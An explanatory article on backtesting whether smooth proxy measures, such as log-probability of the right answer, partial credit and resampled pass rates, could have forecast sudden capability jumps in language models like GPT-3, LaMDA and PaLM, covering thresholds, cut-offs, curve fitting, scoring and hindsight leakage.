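# Retrospective tests of whether continuous proxies foresaw later capability jumps in language models

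## Sudden jumps in test scores and the smoother measures beneath them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from large amounts of text. Developers have made models more capable largely by scaling them up, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more text and more training compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). The error in predicting text falls regularly with scale, a trend researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks are often less regular and can show a capability jump, in which a family of models scores near zero, or no better than guessing, through several increases in scale and then becomes usable for the task within one or two more.

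Some finer-grained measures may start to change before test scores jump. Researchers usually check such a measure with a retrospective test. They use its values on only the smaller or older models to predict how the larger or later models would perform, then compare the prediction with the actual results.

### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of capability jumps from earlier work. One of the simplest is in three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained at eight sizes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave each model the same 2,000 random sums, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct.

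| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Sums exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 80.4% |

Over the first six model sizes, compute grows about 53-fold and the number of correct sums rises from 3 to 18 out of 2,000. The next doubling of compute multiplies the score by nine, and the final increase, of nearly fourteenfold, raises it to 80.4%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 sums in the training text, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

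Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that it could not have been predicted directly by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. On a graph, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this as the most used definition in the academic literature. The definition combines a claim about the curve's shape with a claim about prediction, but a curve that looks abrupt on one measure might have been predictable from another.

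The definition also does not settle where a jump happens. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the score first leaves the floor. Google Research's blog post on the same paper, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describes multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters and jumping after that. The table supports either reading, depending on whether a score of 8.4% counts as having the ability. In a retrospective test, the tester therefore needs to fix a threshold beforehand, a score at which a model counts as having the ability. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-3 crossed somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI tested no model between those sizes.

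The scale at which scores rise above chance depends on the model as well as the task. On a similar arithmetic set, GPT-3's accuracy began to rise at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and that of Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance, despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

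Developers want warning of such jumps partly because they must choose a training design and a budget before they can test the model. When GPT-3 failed to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design of comparable size. PaLM later rose above chance on that task with about eight times the compute and without the redesign. Developers also want warning for safety reasons. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) mentions the worry that larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities without warning, and Berti and colleagues give manipulation and the spread of misinformation as examples of harmful abilities worth predicting. Safeguards take time to build and test, and they are most useful if they are ready before the first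 model that needs them.

### Why an all-or-nothing score can jump

Exact match is a hard metric: an answer with one wrong token earns as little as gibberish. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then pⁿ. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Probability that each token is right (p) | Average number of tokens right | Exact match (p²⁰) | Natural logarithm of p²⁰ |
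|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1.2% | −4.46 |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12.2% | −2.11 |
| 0.95 | 19.0 | 35.8% | −1.03 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% | −0.20 |

Between the top and bottom rows, p rises by about a quarter and exact match rises about seventyfold. At lower values of p, even a large improvement barely shows in exact match. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 takes exact match from roughly one in a million to eight in ten thousand. On a test of 2,000 questions, that is the difference between no correct answers and one or two.

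Schaeffer and colleagues attributed apparent jumps mainly to the choice of metric and secondarily to tests with too few questions to detect low success rates. In their model, the error on each token falls steadily as the network grows. The probability p of getting one token right therefore climbs gradually, while pⁿ, the probability of getting all n tokens right, stays near zero and then rises sharply. They redrew several published jumps as smooth curves by changing the metric.

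Multiple-choice accuracy can produce the same effect in a different way. The model scores 1 if it puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score stays at 0 as the probability of the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then becomes 1 when that probability reaches 0.51. If many questions cross this threshold at around the same scale, accuracy jumps. Exact match and multiple-choice grading together account for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks.

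It is less clear how much of a real jump this explains, because the tokens of an answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned to carry will tend to get all the digits of a sum right together, so exact match will be higher than pⁿ.

Compounding also has a limited effect on short answers. The sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four digits, and with n = 4 the GPT-3 scores imply that p rose only from about 0.20 to 0.31 over the first 53-fold increase in compute, then to 0.54 with the next doubling and to 0.95 at the largest size. By this rough estimate, growth in the per-digit probability also accelerated. Wei and colleagues raised a related objection that on three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give credit for partly correct text.

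### Three kinds of continuous proxy

A continuous proxy is a finer-grained measure that can change while the hard metric is still flat. Researchers have tested three families of these proxies. One of the GPT-3 sums, 556 + 497 = 1053, shows how they differ. Suppose a small model drops a carry and answers 1043, so its exact-match score is zero.

To compute the log-probability proxy, the tester feeds in the question followed by the correct answer and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of that answer. What the model itself wrote doesn't affect the result. If the four digits received probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 (invented figures), the log-probability is about −3.0. A larger model that still writes 1043 might give the 5 a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which would raise the proxy to about −1.9.

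This measure takes the least compute of the three, because it needs only one pass through the model per question and generates no text. It requires a reference answer, so it suits arithmetic better than essays or computer programs, which can be right in many different ways. It also requires either the model's weights or a service that returns probabilities for text the user supplies, and many commercial services do not return these.

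To measure the resampled pass rate, the tester has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and records the share of attempts that succeed. The model in the example should produce 1053 in about 5 of every 100 attempts if its tokens are sampled at exactly the probabilities it assigns. So this proxy and the log-probability measure nearly the same thing when the answer is short and has only one correct form. They diverge when the model can write out its working before it answers, or when many different outputs would pass.

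A related measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the pass rate is r, pass@k is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. For a 5% pass rate and 20 attempts, pass@k is 64%.

Resampling requires only query access to the model and a reliable way to check its answers, not access to probabilities. It takes more attempts as the ability gets rarer, which is when an early warning would be most valuable. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts at the question to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

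Partial credit scores the parts of an answer that are right. Scored digit by digit, 1043 earns three out of four because one digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer. If each digit counts as a token, the edit distance for 1043 is 1. On longer tasks, partial credit is given for completed steps or subtasks.

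Partial-credit scoring requires only one attempt per question and access to the model's output. The main work is designing a marking scheme that rewards progress towards the ability rather than something easier. For instance, more than half of all sums of two three-digit numbers begin with a 1, so a model can often earn credit for the first digit by guessing 1, without adding anything. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that, for many real tasks, nobody may know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it.

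### What would count as a warning

Arguments about proxies often run together three claims of increasing strength:

- The proxy rises smoothly with scale.
- Someone with only the smaller models could have extrapolated the proxy to the larger ones.
- The extrapolation would have said at what scale the ability becomes usable.

An analyst can show that a measure improved smoothly once every model is on the graph, but the measure is a warning only if it could have predicted the jump beforehand. Wei and colleagues found that on six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, the model's error in predicting the correct answer had been falling at sizes where the scores were still close to random. They nonetheless concluded that this gave no straightforward way of predicting the jumps. On the three tasks with written answers, the error curve also bent at the scale where the score jumped.

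Even an accurate extrapolation of the proxy may not be enough, because a small error can grow when the proxy is converted into a score. If a forecaster predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 for the 20-token answer and the true figure is 0.97, the forecast score is 36% and the actual score is 54%. With a usable threshold of 50%, the model has an ability that the forecaster expected it to lack.

Windows on Theory compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Unlike a coach, who knows the hurdle's height, a forecaster usually does not know what proxy value a model needs to succeed at a task until some model has succeeded.

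The GPT-3 arithmetic results allow a crude test of all three claims, because 2,000 questions are enough to measure success rates below 1%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of compute and score for the six smallest models passes within a factor of about 1.6 of every score, which looks like a usable trend. Extended to larger models, the line predicts scores of 1.3% at 13 billion parameters and 4% at 175 billion, but the models scored 8.4% and 80.4%. The line does not reach 50% until about 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 400 times the compute of the 175-billion-parameter model.

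## Setting up and scoring a retrospective test

A retrospective test, or backtest, has five steps. The tester chooses an ability and its threshold, decides which models the forecast may use, picks a proxy and a curve using only data from those models, extrapolates the curve, and scores the forecast. The order matters because a tester who makes any of these choices after seeing the later models' scores can make the forecast look better than it would have been at the time.

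### The ability and its usable threshold

The tester defines the ability by writing down the questions, the hard metric, the prompt and any tools the model may use. Tools can matter as much as the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a deliberately simple set-up, scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks. The same model scored 62.2% with the best public set-up. If the threshold is 50%, the model has the ability only in the second set-up.

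A score of 50% is a convenient threshold for usability because scores usually climb fastest near the middle of the range, so noise has the least effect on when they cross it. But 50% has no particular connection with use. A bookkeeping program that is right half the time is worthless, while a program that finds a working cyberattack on one try in a hundred may be dangerous, since its user can keep trying. A threshold based on the intended use is more informative, but if it is near 0 or 100%, it is harder to tell when scores cross it. On multiple-choice tests, the tester also has to allow for guessing. With four options, the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score is 62.5%.

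In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) recommends an absolute threshold over one defined as a share of the best score a model eventually reaches. Howe first set the threshold at half of each training run's maximum score, but a single outlier late in one run broke the definition. A forecaster also could not have known that maximum in advance.

### The cut-off

The cut-off is the largest model, or the latest release date, whose results the forecast may use. The cleanest test uses a model ladder, a set of models that share one training recipe but differ in compute. The forecaster uses results from the models below the cut-off to predict results for those above it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that a model's error in predicting text corresponds to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same. This favours ladders, though a developer's next model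 may not follow the old recipe.

Most open model families have only three to five sizes, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled 77 models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They fit their forecasts on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) and tested them on the other 30. Pooling adds data points along the curve, but some families get much more ability than others from the same compute.

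Splitting models by release date comes closest to a real forecaster's position. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted their curves to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, which gave them three tests from one data set. The risk is that training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used earlier generations of models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, then checked the estimate on later ones. The estimate held up well on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising.

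If developers do not publish their compute, the tester can hold out the top scorers, as Ruan and colleagues did with the best 10% of models on two agent benchmarks. This ensures that the test forecasts from weaker models to stronger ones. However, the tester needs the final ranking to make the split, so the split may not match any date when someone could have made the forecast.

An earlier cut-off gives a longer warning but leaves less data to extrapolate from. It must at least come before the jump. On two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that too many models below their usual cut-off were already close to perfect, so they lowered it to a quarter of its usual value. This made the test harder, but they did it after seeing the scores. A rule fixed beforehand, such as "use only models that score below 5%", would have left no room for judgement.

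The cut-off applies to every calculation used in the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues summarised each model's general ability as a weighted combination of its benchmark scores. At each step they recomputed the weights from the models available by then and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. Weights based on all 38 models would have brought information from later models into the earlier forecasts.

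### The proxy and the curve

Data from before the cut-off can show whether a proxy is worth extrapolating. The proxy should differ between small models by more than its measurement noise and generally improve with compute. These data cannot show whether the proxy will later track the hard metric, because small models all score near zero on that metric.

Some proxies depend on later models, which is easy to overlook. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes rBridge, which weights a small model's log-probabilities using a reasoning trace from a frontier model. If that frontier model came out after the cut-off, nobody could have computed the proxy at the time. Even a simple proxy, such as error on ordinary text, requires choosing the text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that changing that text could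 reverse which of two training corpora seemed to give better task scores.

For a loss, the usual curve is a power law in compute, often with a constant added for the error that no amount of compute removes. For a score between 0 and 1, it is an S-shaped curve. To choose between candidate curves without using the target, the tester can hold out the largest models below the cut-off, fit each curve to the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-out models. This checks a shorter extrapolation than the real test requires. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling trends and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a curve can safely cover.

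Curves that fit the small models almost equally well can make very different predictions for larger ones. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026, *Ambiguous Fits*) found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest model in the data, the curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. On four real ladders, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by 14-fold to 146-fold, partly because that procedure does not always find the best fit. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the nearly optimal curves.

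### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Loss per token is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token of the right answer. For this ladder, it is 0.5 × (C/10²⁰)^(−0.3), where C is training compute in FLOPs. Each answer has 20 tokens. If the tokens are independent and the questions equally hard, the exact-match score is exp(−20 × loss), the relationship Schaeffer and colleagues used. The last column shows a forecast that starts from the correct loss but uses an exponent of −0.27 instead of −0.3.

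| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss per token | Exact match | Forecast with exponent 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.500 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 10²¹ | 0.251 | 0.67% | 0.47% |
| 10²² | 0.126 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| 10²³ | 0.063 | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.032 | 53.2% | 43.5% |

Suppose the cut-off is 10²¹ FLOPs and the usable threshold is 50%. A tester who gave the 10²¹ model 100 questions and counted exact answers would expect 0.67 correct, with a 51% chance of seeing none and a 34% chance of seeing exactly one. The 10²⁰ model would almost certainly get none. The two accuracy scores would therefore probably be 0% and 0%, or 0% and 1%, and neither pair gives a usable slope. A score of zero out of 100 is also compatible with any true success rate up to about 3%. The loss halves between the same two models, and the tester can measure that on the same 100 questions because the loss does not depend on what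 the model would answer.

The score reaches 50% when 20 × loss equals the natural logarithm of 2, which gives a loss of 0.0347. Solving for compute gives 10²⁰ × (0.5/0.0347)^(1/0.3), or about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. An exponent of 0.27 gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is about 2.7 times too high, even though the two curves' losses at the cut-off, 0.251 and 0.269, differ by only 7%. The calculation raises the ratio of losses to the power of one over the exponent, so a small error in the exponent has a larger effect the further the curve is extrapolated.

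The assumption of equally hard questions also matters. If half the questions had a loss of 0.05 per token and half had 0.45, the average would still be 0.25, but exact match would be about 18% instead of 0.67%, with nearly all the correct answers coming from the easy half.

### Scoring the forecast

| Score | Definition | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Distance from the cut-off, or from the first alarm, to the crossing | From 10²¹ to 7.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 730-fold |
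| Error at the target model | Forecast score minus actual score, in percentage points | At 10²⁴ FLOPs, 43.5 − 53.2 = 9.7 points too low |
| Error in the crossing | Forecast crossing divided by actual crossing | 2.7 times too late |
| Miss | A jump that the proxy did not signal | Yes, if the question was whether the 10²⁴ model would reach 50% |
| False alarm | A signal that no jump followed | None possible, since the ability arrived |
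| Coverage | Share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals | Needs many forecasts |

A tester can express lead as a ratio of compute, in months or in training steps. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, a 730-fold lead in compute is roughly seven years, and a forecast that puts a crossing at 2.7 times too much compute is about a year late. Lead means little without accuracy, because a tester can lengthen it at will by moving the cut-off back. High accuracy can also mislead if the rule gives no lead. Howe notes that a rule that simply detects the jump as it happens can perfectly rank training runs by when an ability appears, and calls this a nowcast.

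The error in percentage points is easy to average over many tasks, but it makes forecasts near the floor look better than they are. In the example, the same misjudged exponent produces an error of 0.2 points at 10²¹ FLOPs and 9.7 points at 10²⁴. The error in the predicted crossing point avoids this problem and is closer to what a developer planning safeguards needs, but measuring it requires models just below and just above the crossing. The GPT-3 models crossed 50% on three-digit addition somewhere within a nearly fourteenfold gap in compute, so testers can't use them to distinguish a perfect forecast from one that was several times off.

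Counting misses and false alarms requires a deadline as well as a threshold. Without a deadline, a forecaster can defend any false alarm by saying the ability will appear later. This scoring also reduces each forecast to a yes or no, which can be harsh. The example counts as a miss even though the predicted score was within 10 points.

Coverage tests whether the forecaster's stated uncertainty was accurate. About 80% of outcomes should fall within 80% intervals. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, simulated loss data and found that standard 95% intervals contained only 61% of the outcomes beyond the range of the fitted models. They then used conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals from a curve's errors on data held back from the fit, and got 89.7% coverage with a target of 90%. This method relies on those errors resembling the errors at larger scale,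 which may not hold if the recipe changes. Testers should also report the width of the intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the score.

### Baselines and abilities that never arrived

Whether an error of 10 points is good depends on how well a forecaster could have done without the proxy. The simplest baseline repeats the last observed value. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) uses this baseline to judge language models' forecasts of training runs. In one case, Claude Opus 5 saw the first 20% of a run and a description of the set-up, then forecast the later loss with an average error of 0.045, against 1.24 for the baseline. Without the description, the error was 0.58. All eight outcomes fell inside the model's 80% intervals, but eight points on one curve are too few to estimate coverage reliably.

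A fairer baseline for a proxy's forecast is an extrapolation of the hard metric itself from the same models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline, and Ruan and colleagues compare their forecasts with ones based on training compute or model size. In the invented example, a forecast of no change from the 0% seen at 10²¹ FLOPs would be off by 53 percentage points at 10²⁴, compared with 9.7 for the proxy. The same forecast would be perfect for an ability that never appears.

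Tests therefore need to include some abilities that models never gained, and many don't. Van Adrichem and colleagues exclude combinations of model family and benchmark on which every model scored zero, because they consider prediction trivial in those cases, but it is trivial only for someone who already knows the outcome. A forecaster who saw a proxy improving on such a benchmark might well have predicted a jump that never came, and excluding these cases leaves such false alarms uncounted.

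*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colony collapse, explains that the probability of a signal given a collapse differs from the probability of a collapse given a signal, and that someone deciding whether to act needs the second. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 tasks will jump, and that a proxy gives a signal for 9 of those 10 and for 18 of the other 90. A test on the 10 tasks that jumped would report a 90% success rate, but only 9 of the 27 signals, or one in three, would precede a jump.

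The number of such cases also matters. If a proxy raises no false alarms on 10 abilities that the models never acquired, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers can look for these cases in existing benchmarks or, as Howe did, train models that cannot acquire the ability.

### How hindsight leaks in

A tester who tries several metrics and reports the smoothest has used the later models' results to choose it, even if the published curve stops at the cut-off. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps on at most five of them, so a tester has many smooth ones to choose from. Testers can guard against this by naming the proxy before the test and reporting every task on which they tried it.

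The choice of tasks can leak the answer in the same way. Ruan and colleagues drew their main tests of emergent abilities from tasks that Wei and colleagues had already listed as emergent. Those tasks are a natural place to look for jumps, but a forecaster who uses them already knows that a jump is coming and has only its timing left to predict. Results vary more on a less selected set of tasks. When Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

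Curve fitting leaves even more room to steer a test towards a known result. With ranges as wide as those Mlodozeniec and Frei found, someone who knows the target can pick a curve that hits it and defend the choice by its good fit to the small models. Readers often cannot check, since only 28 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey describe how they fitted their curves and only 19 provide analysis code. Milder versions of this problem are common in careful work. Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's benchmark scores in three numbers, partly because three gave the best performance in most of their experiments. If that includes performance on the held-out models, the results they were trying to predict influenced the choice of three. They did check how much their results depended on that choice.

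The later models may also have been trained on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 80.1% of the test questions and answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base could do so for 0.8%. Marking the leaked questions as wrong cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, which is a harsh correction because the model might have solved some of them anyway. If such a model is the target of a retrospective test, memorisation will look like a capability jump and a sound forecast will look far too low. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that parts of BIG-Bench accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results, so GPT-4 is a poor target for many of the best-known jumps.

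Developers can also prepare a model for a type of task without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as legitimate but say it makes models hard to compare, because newer models may have had more of this preparation. Once they adjusted for it, apparent jumps largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric could not explain. New questions protect against leaked answers but not against this kind of preparation, so a retrospective test should compare models with similar training.

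### The objection that any curve can be straightened

Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper objected in forum discussions that an analyst can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by rescaling the axis. The objection applies to retrospective tests generally, because it means that finding a scale on which past progress looks smooth is no evidence that anyone could have foreseen it. The critics added that people chose accuracy before they knew how models would scale, whereas measures such as token edit distance were introduced afterwards to explain the jumps away.

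The invented example shows how easy this is. Exact match rises from 0.005% to 53%, but taking the negative logarithm of the score, and then the logarithm of that, gives a perfectly straight line against the logarithm of compute.

Others replied that some proxies can be named in advance. Partial credit for a nearly correct answer is common in marking, and testers may have ignored it mainly because it takes more work to apply. The log-probability of the right answer is an even clearer case, since it is the quantity that language-model training improves. Testers can specify both measures today for tasks that no model can do. One defender predicted that these measures would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks, and a critic asked what the measures had successfully predicted so far.

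The objection holds for curves redrawn afterwards, but not for a proxy and formula fixed beforehand. For GPT-4, OpenAI assumed the same form as the straightening formula in the example, with the average negative logarithm of the pass rate on programming problems falling as a power of compute, and committed to its predictions before training had finished. Rescaling also cannot supply missing information. If every small model scores 0 out of 100, the logarithm of the score is undefined, and no choice of axis produces a trend.

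### Hindcasts and registered forecasts

A hindcast applies a forecasting method to old data after the outcome is available. A registered forecast is recorded and dated before the outcome exists. Registration prevents most of the leaks above, because the forecaster cannot choose a metric, curve or cut-off to suit a result that nobody has seen.

It does not remove selection altogether. OpenAI's predictions left out the 15 hardest problems in its programming test because the method required every small model to solve each problem at least once. A jump from zero would have been most informative on those problems. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them about four months later on 20 newer models. But stronger models had already made the jump on their emergent tasks by May, so the check tested whether the curve held for new models, not whether anyone could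 have predicted the jump.

A retrospective fit can also look more accurate than a forecast made in advance. On the larger models of Delphi, a public ladder, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average loss error of 0.0093 for its own later fit and 0.0182 for the forecast the Delphi team made in advance. The later method may be better, but its developers also worked when the results were already available.

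Registered forecasts accumulate slowly because each large training run gives one outcome per task. A developer could also register many forecasts and publicise only the successes. Hindcasts can cover hundreds of tasks and several cut-offs with little effort. To get some of the advantages of both, a tester can develop a method on one set of tasks, freeze every setting, and score it once on tasks or training runs not used to design it.

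## What log-probabilities showed before accuracy moved

The early evidence for log-probability proxies comes mostly from rescoring model families after their accuracy had jumped, not from hindcasts. Researchers replaced accuracy with probabilities and checked whether the new curve had moved before the jump. This work shows which probabilities move before a jump and which stay flat, which a forecaster needs to know before fitting a curve, but it doesn't measure how much warning a forecaster would have had.

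### The breakthrough score in BIG-Bench

Srivastava and colleagues, who published BIG-Bench in 2022, sorted its tasks by how scores grew with model size. They used two measures, whose formulas appear in a later study by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. Both start from the gain I, which is the best score in a model family minus the worst, with a minus sign if the worst came from a larger model than the best. If d is the change in score from one model size to the next, then:

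- linearity = I / √(mean of d²)
- breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

A few very large steps barely affect a median, so breakthroughness is high when most steps are tiny and one or two are huge. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the total gain is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25, so breakthroughness is 321. Linearity is about 2.9. If the score had climbed in seven equal steps, both measures would equal 7.

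Breakthroughness is sensitive to noise in scores near the floor. If the median step had been 0.05 points, the value would have been 1,605 without the jump being meaningfully bigger. Calculating it also requires the largest model's score, so it can only identify a jump afterwards. Xia and colleagues found the two formulas insufficient for classifying tasks and also checked the curves by hand.

Srivastava and colleagues also noticed that cross-entropy (the log-probability proxy with its sign reversed, averaged over the questions) could change smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped. They discussed whether the choice of metric might explain part of the jumps, and later studies took up this idea.

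### Six tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped

Wei and colleagues analyzed LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell before the model's scores improved. Three tasks required written answers (arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words), and three were multiple choice. On all six, LaMDA models scored close to random up to about 10²² FLOPs, or 27 billion parameters.

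The loss curves on the written tasks bent where the scores jumped, so a line drawn through the smaller models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues also plotted the wrong options and found that the loss fell on right and wrong options together, diverging only at the scale where accuracy began to climb. Even if the probabilities of the options have to add up to 1, both losses can fall when larger models give less extreme probabilities.

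Average log-probability, used as a proxy, can improve a great deal while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a small model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half. Its average log-probability is −2.31 for both the right and the wrong options. A larger model that gives every option 0.5 averages −0.69 on both. Both models are right half the time, and the larger one is only less confident.

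Wei and colleagues did not extrapolate any of these curves or claim that they explained the jumps. One of the multiple-choice tasks also had only 32 questions, too few to pinpoint where its curves diverge.

### Redrawing GPT-3's arithmetic

The 2023 reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues supports continuous proxies in general, but its GPT-3 experiment used token edit distance, a form of partial credit, rather than log-probabilities. They tested the four model sizes that OpenAI then offered, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the sharp rise in accuracy became a steady improvement.

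With enough additional test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was measurably above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted by the formula pⁿ, where p is the probability of getting each token right and n is the number of tokens in the answer.

Both results are informative about the metric, but neither is a forecast. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, and most of the rise in accuracy occurs between them. With only four points, we cannot tell whether the smoother measure rose steadily across that gap or changed slope within it.

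Schaeffer and colleagues computed the breakthrough score for every combination of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench, and found that few metrics produce jumps. They warned that some jumps may be due to chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations. They also addressed the finding that jumps persist under partial-credit metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score the overlap between a model's text and a reference. In their simulations, both metrics dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU in its usual form is zero unless at least one run of four tokens matches. Partial-credit metrics like these can therefore jump for much the same reason as exact match.

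The closest they came to testing a log-probability proxy was on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped. They replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. For one question it is

Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the probability given to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0 and a fully confident wrong one scores 2. On the redrawn plots the jumps disappeared.

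Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. The experiment proves that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced all the published ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly said that real jumps may exist.

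### Exams on which the probabilities stayed flat

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which even continuous measures gave no early sign of improvement. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores against pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting its training text) rather than compute.

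Performance on eight of the datasets improved from the start. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a Chinese equivalent), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes scored at chance level until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed near chance on all four.

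Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option began to improve only at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score started falling earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, because it is right a quarter of the time. It can halve that error without knowing any answers by spreading its probability evenly, for the same reason that hedging improved the log-probability in the two-option example.

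Du and colleagues also used this guessing baseline to reinterpret the LaMDA plots. They calculated that, on the four tasks Schaeffer and colleagues had redrawn, only the largest model beat guessing. The calculation assumes that the plotted Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from a value that otherwise looked too low. If they are right, the smooth curves mostly show small models approaching the guessing baseline.

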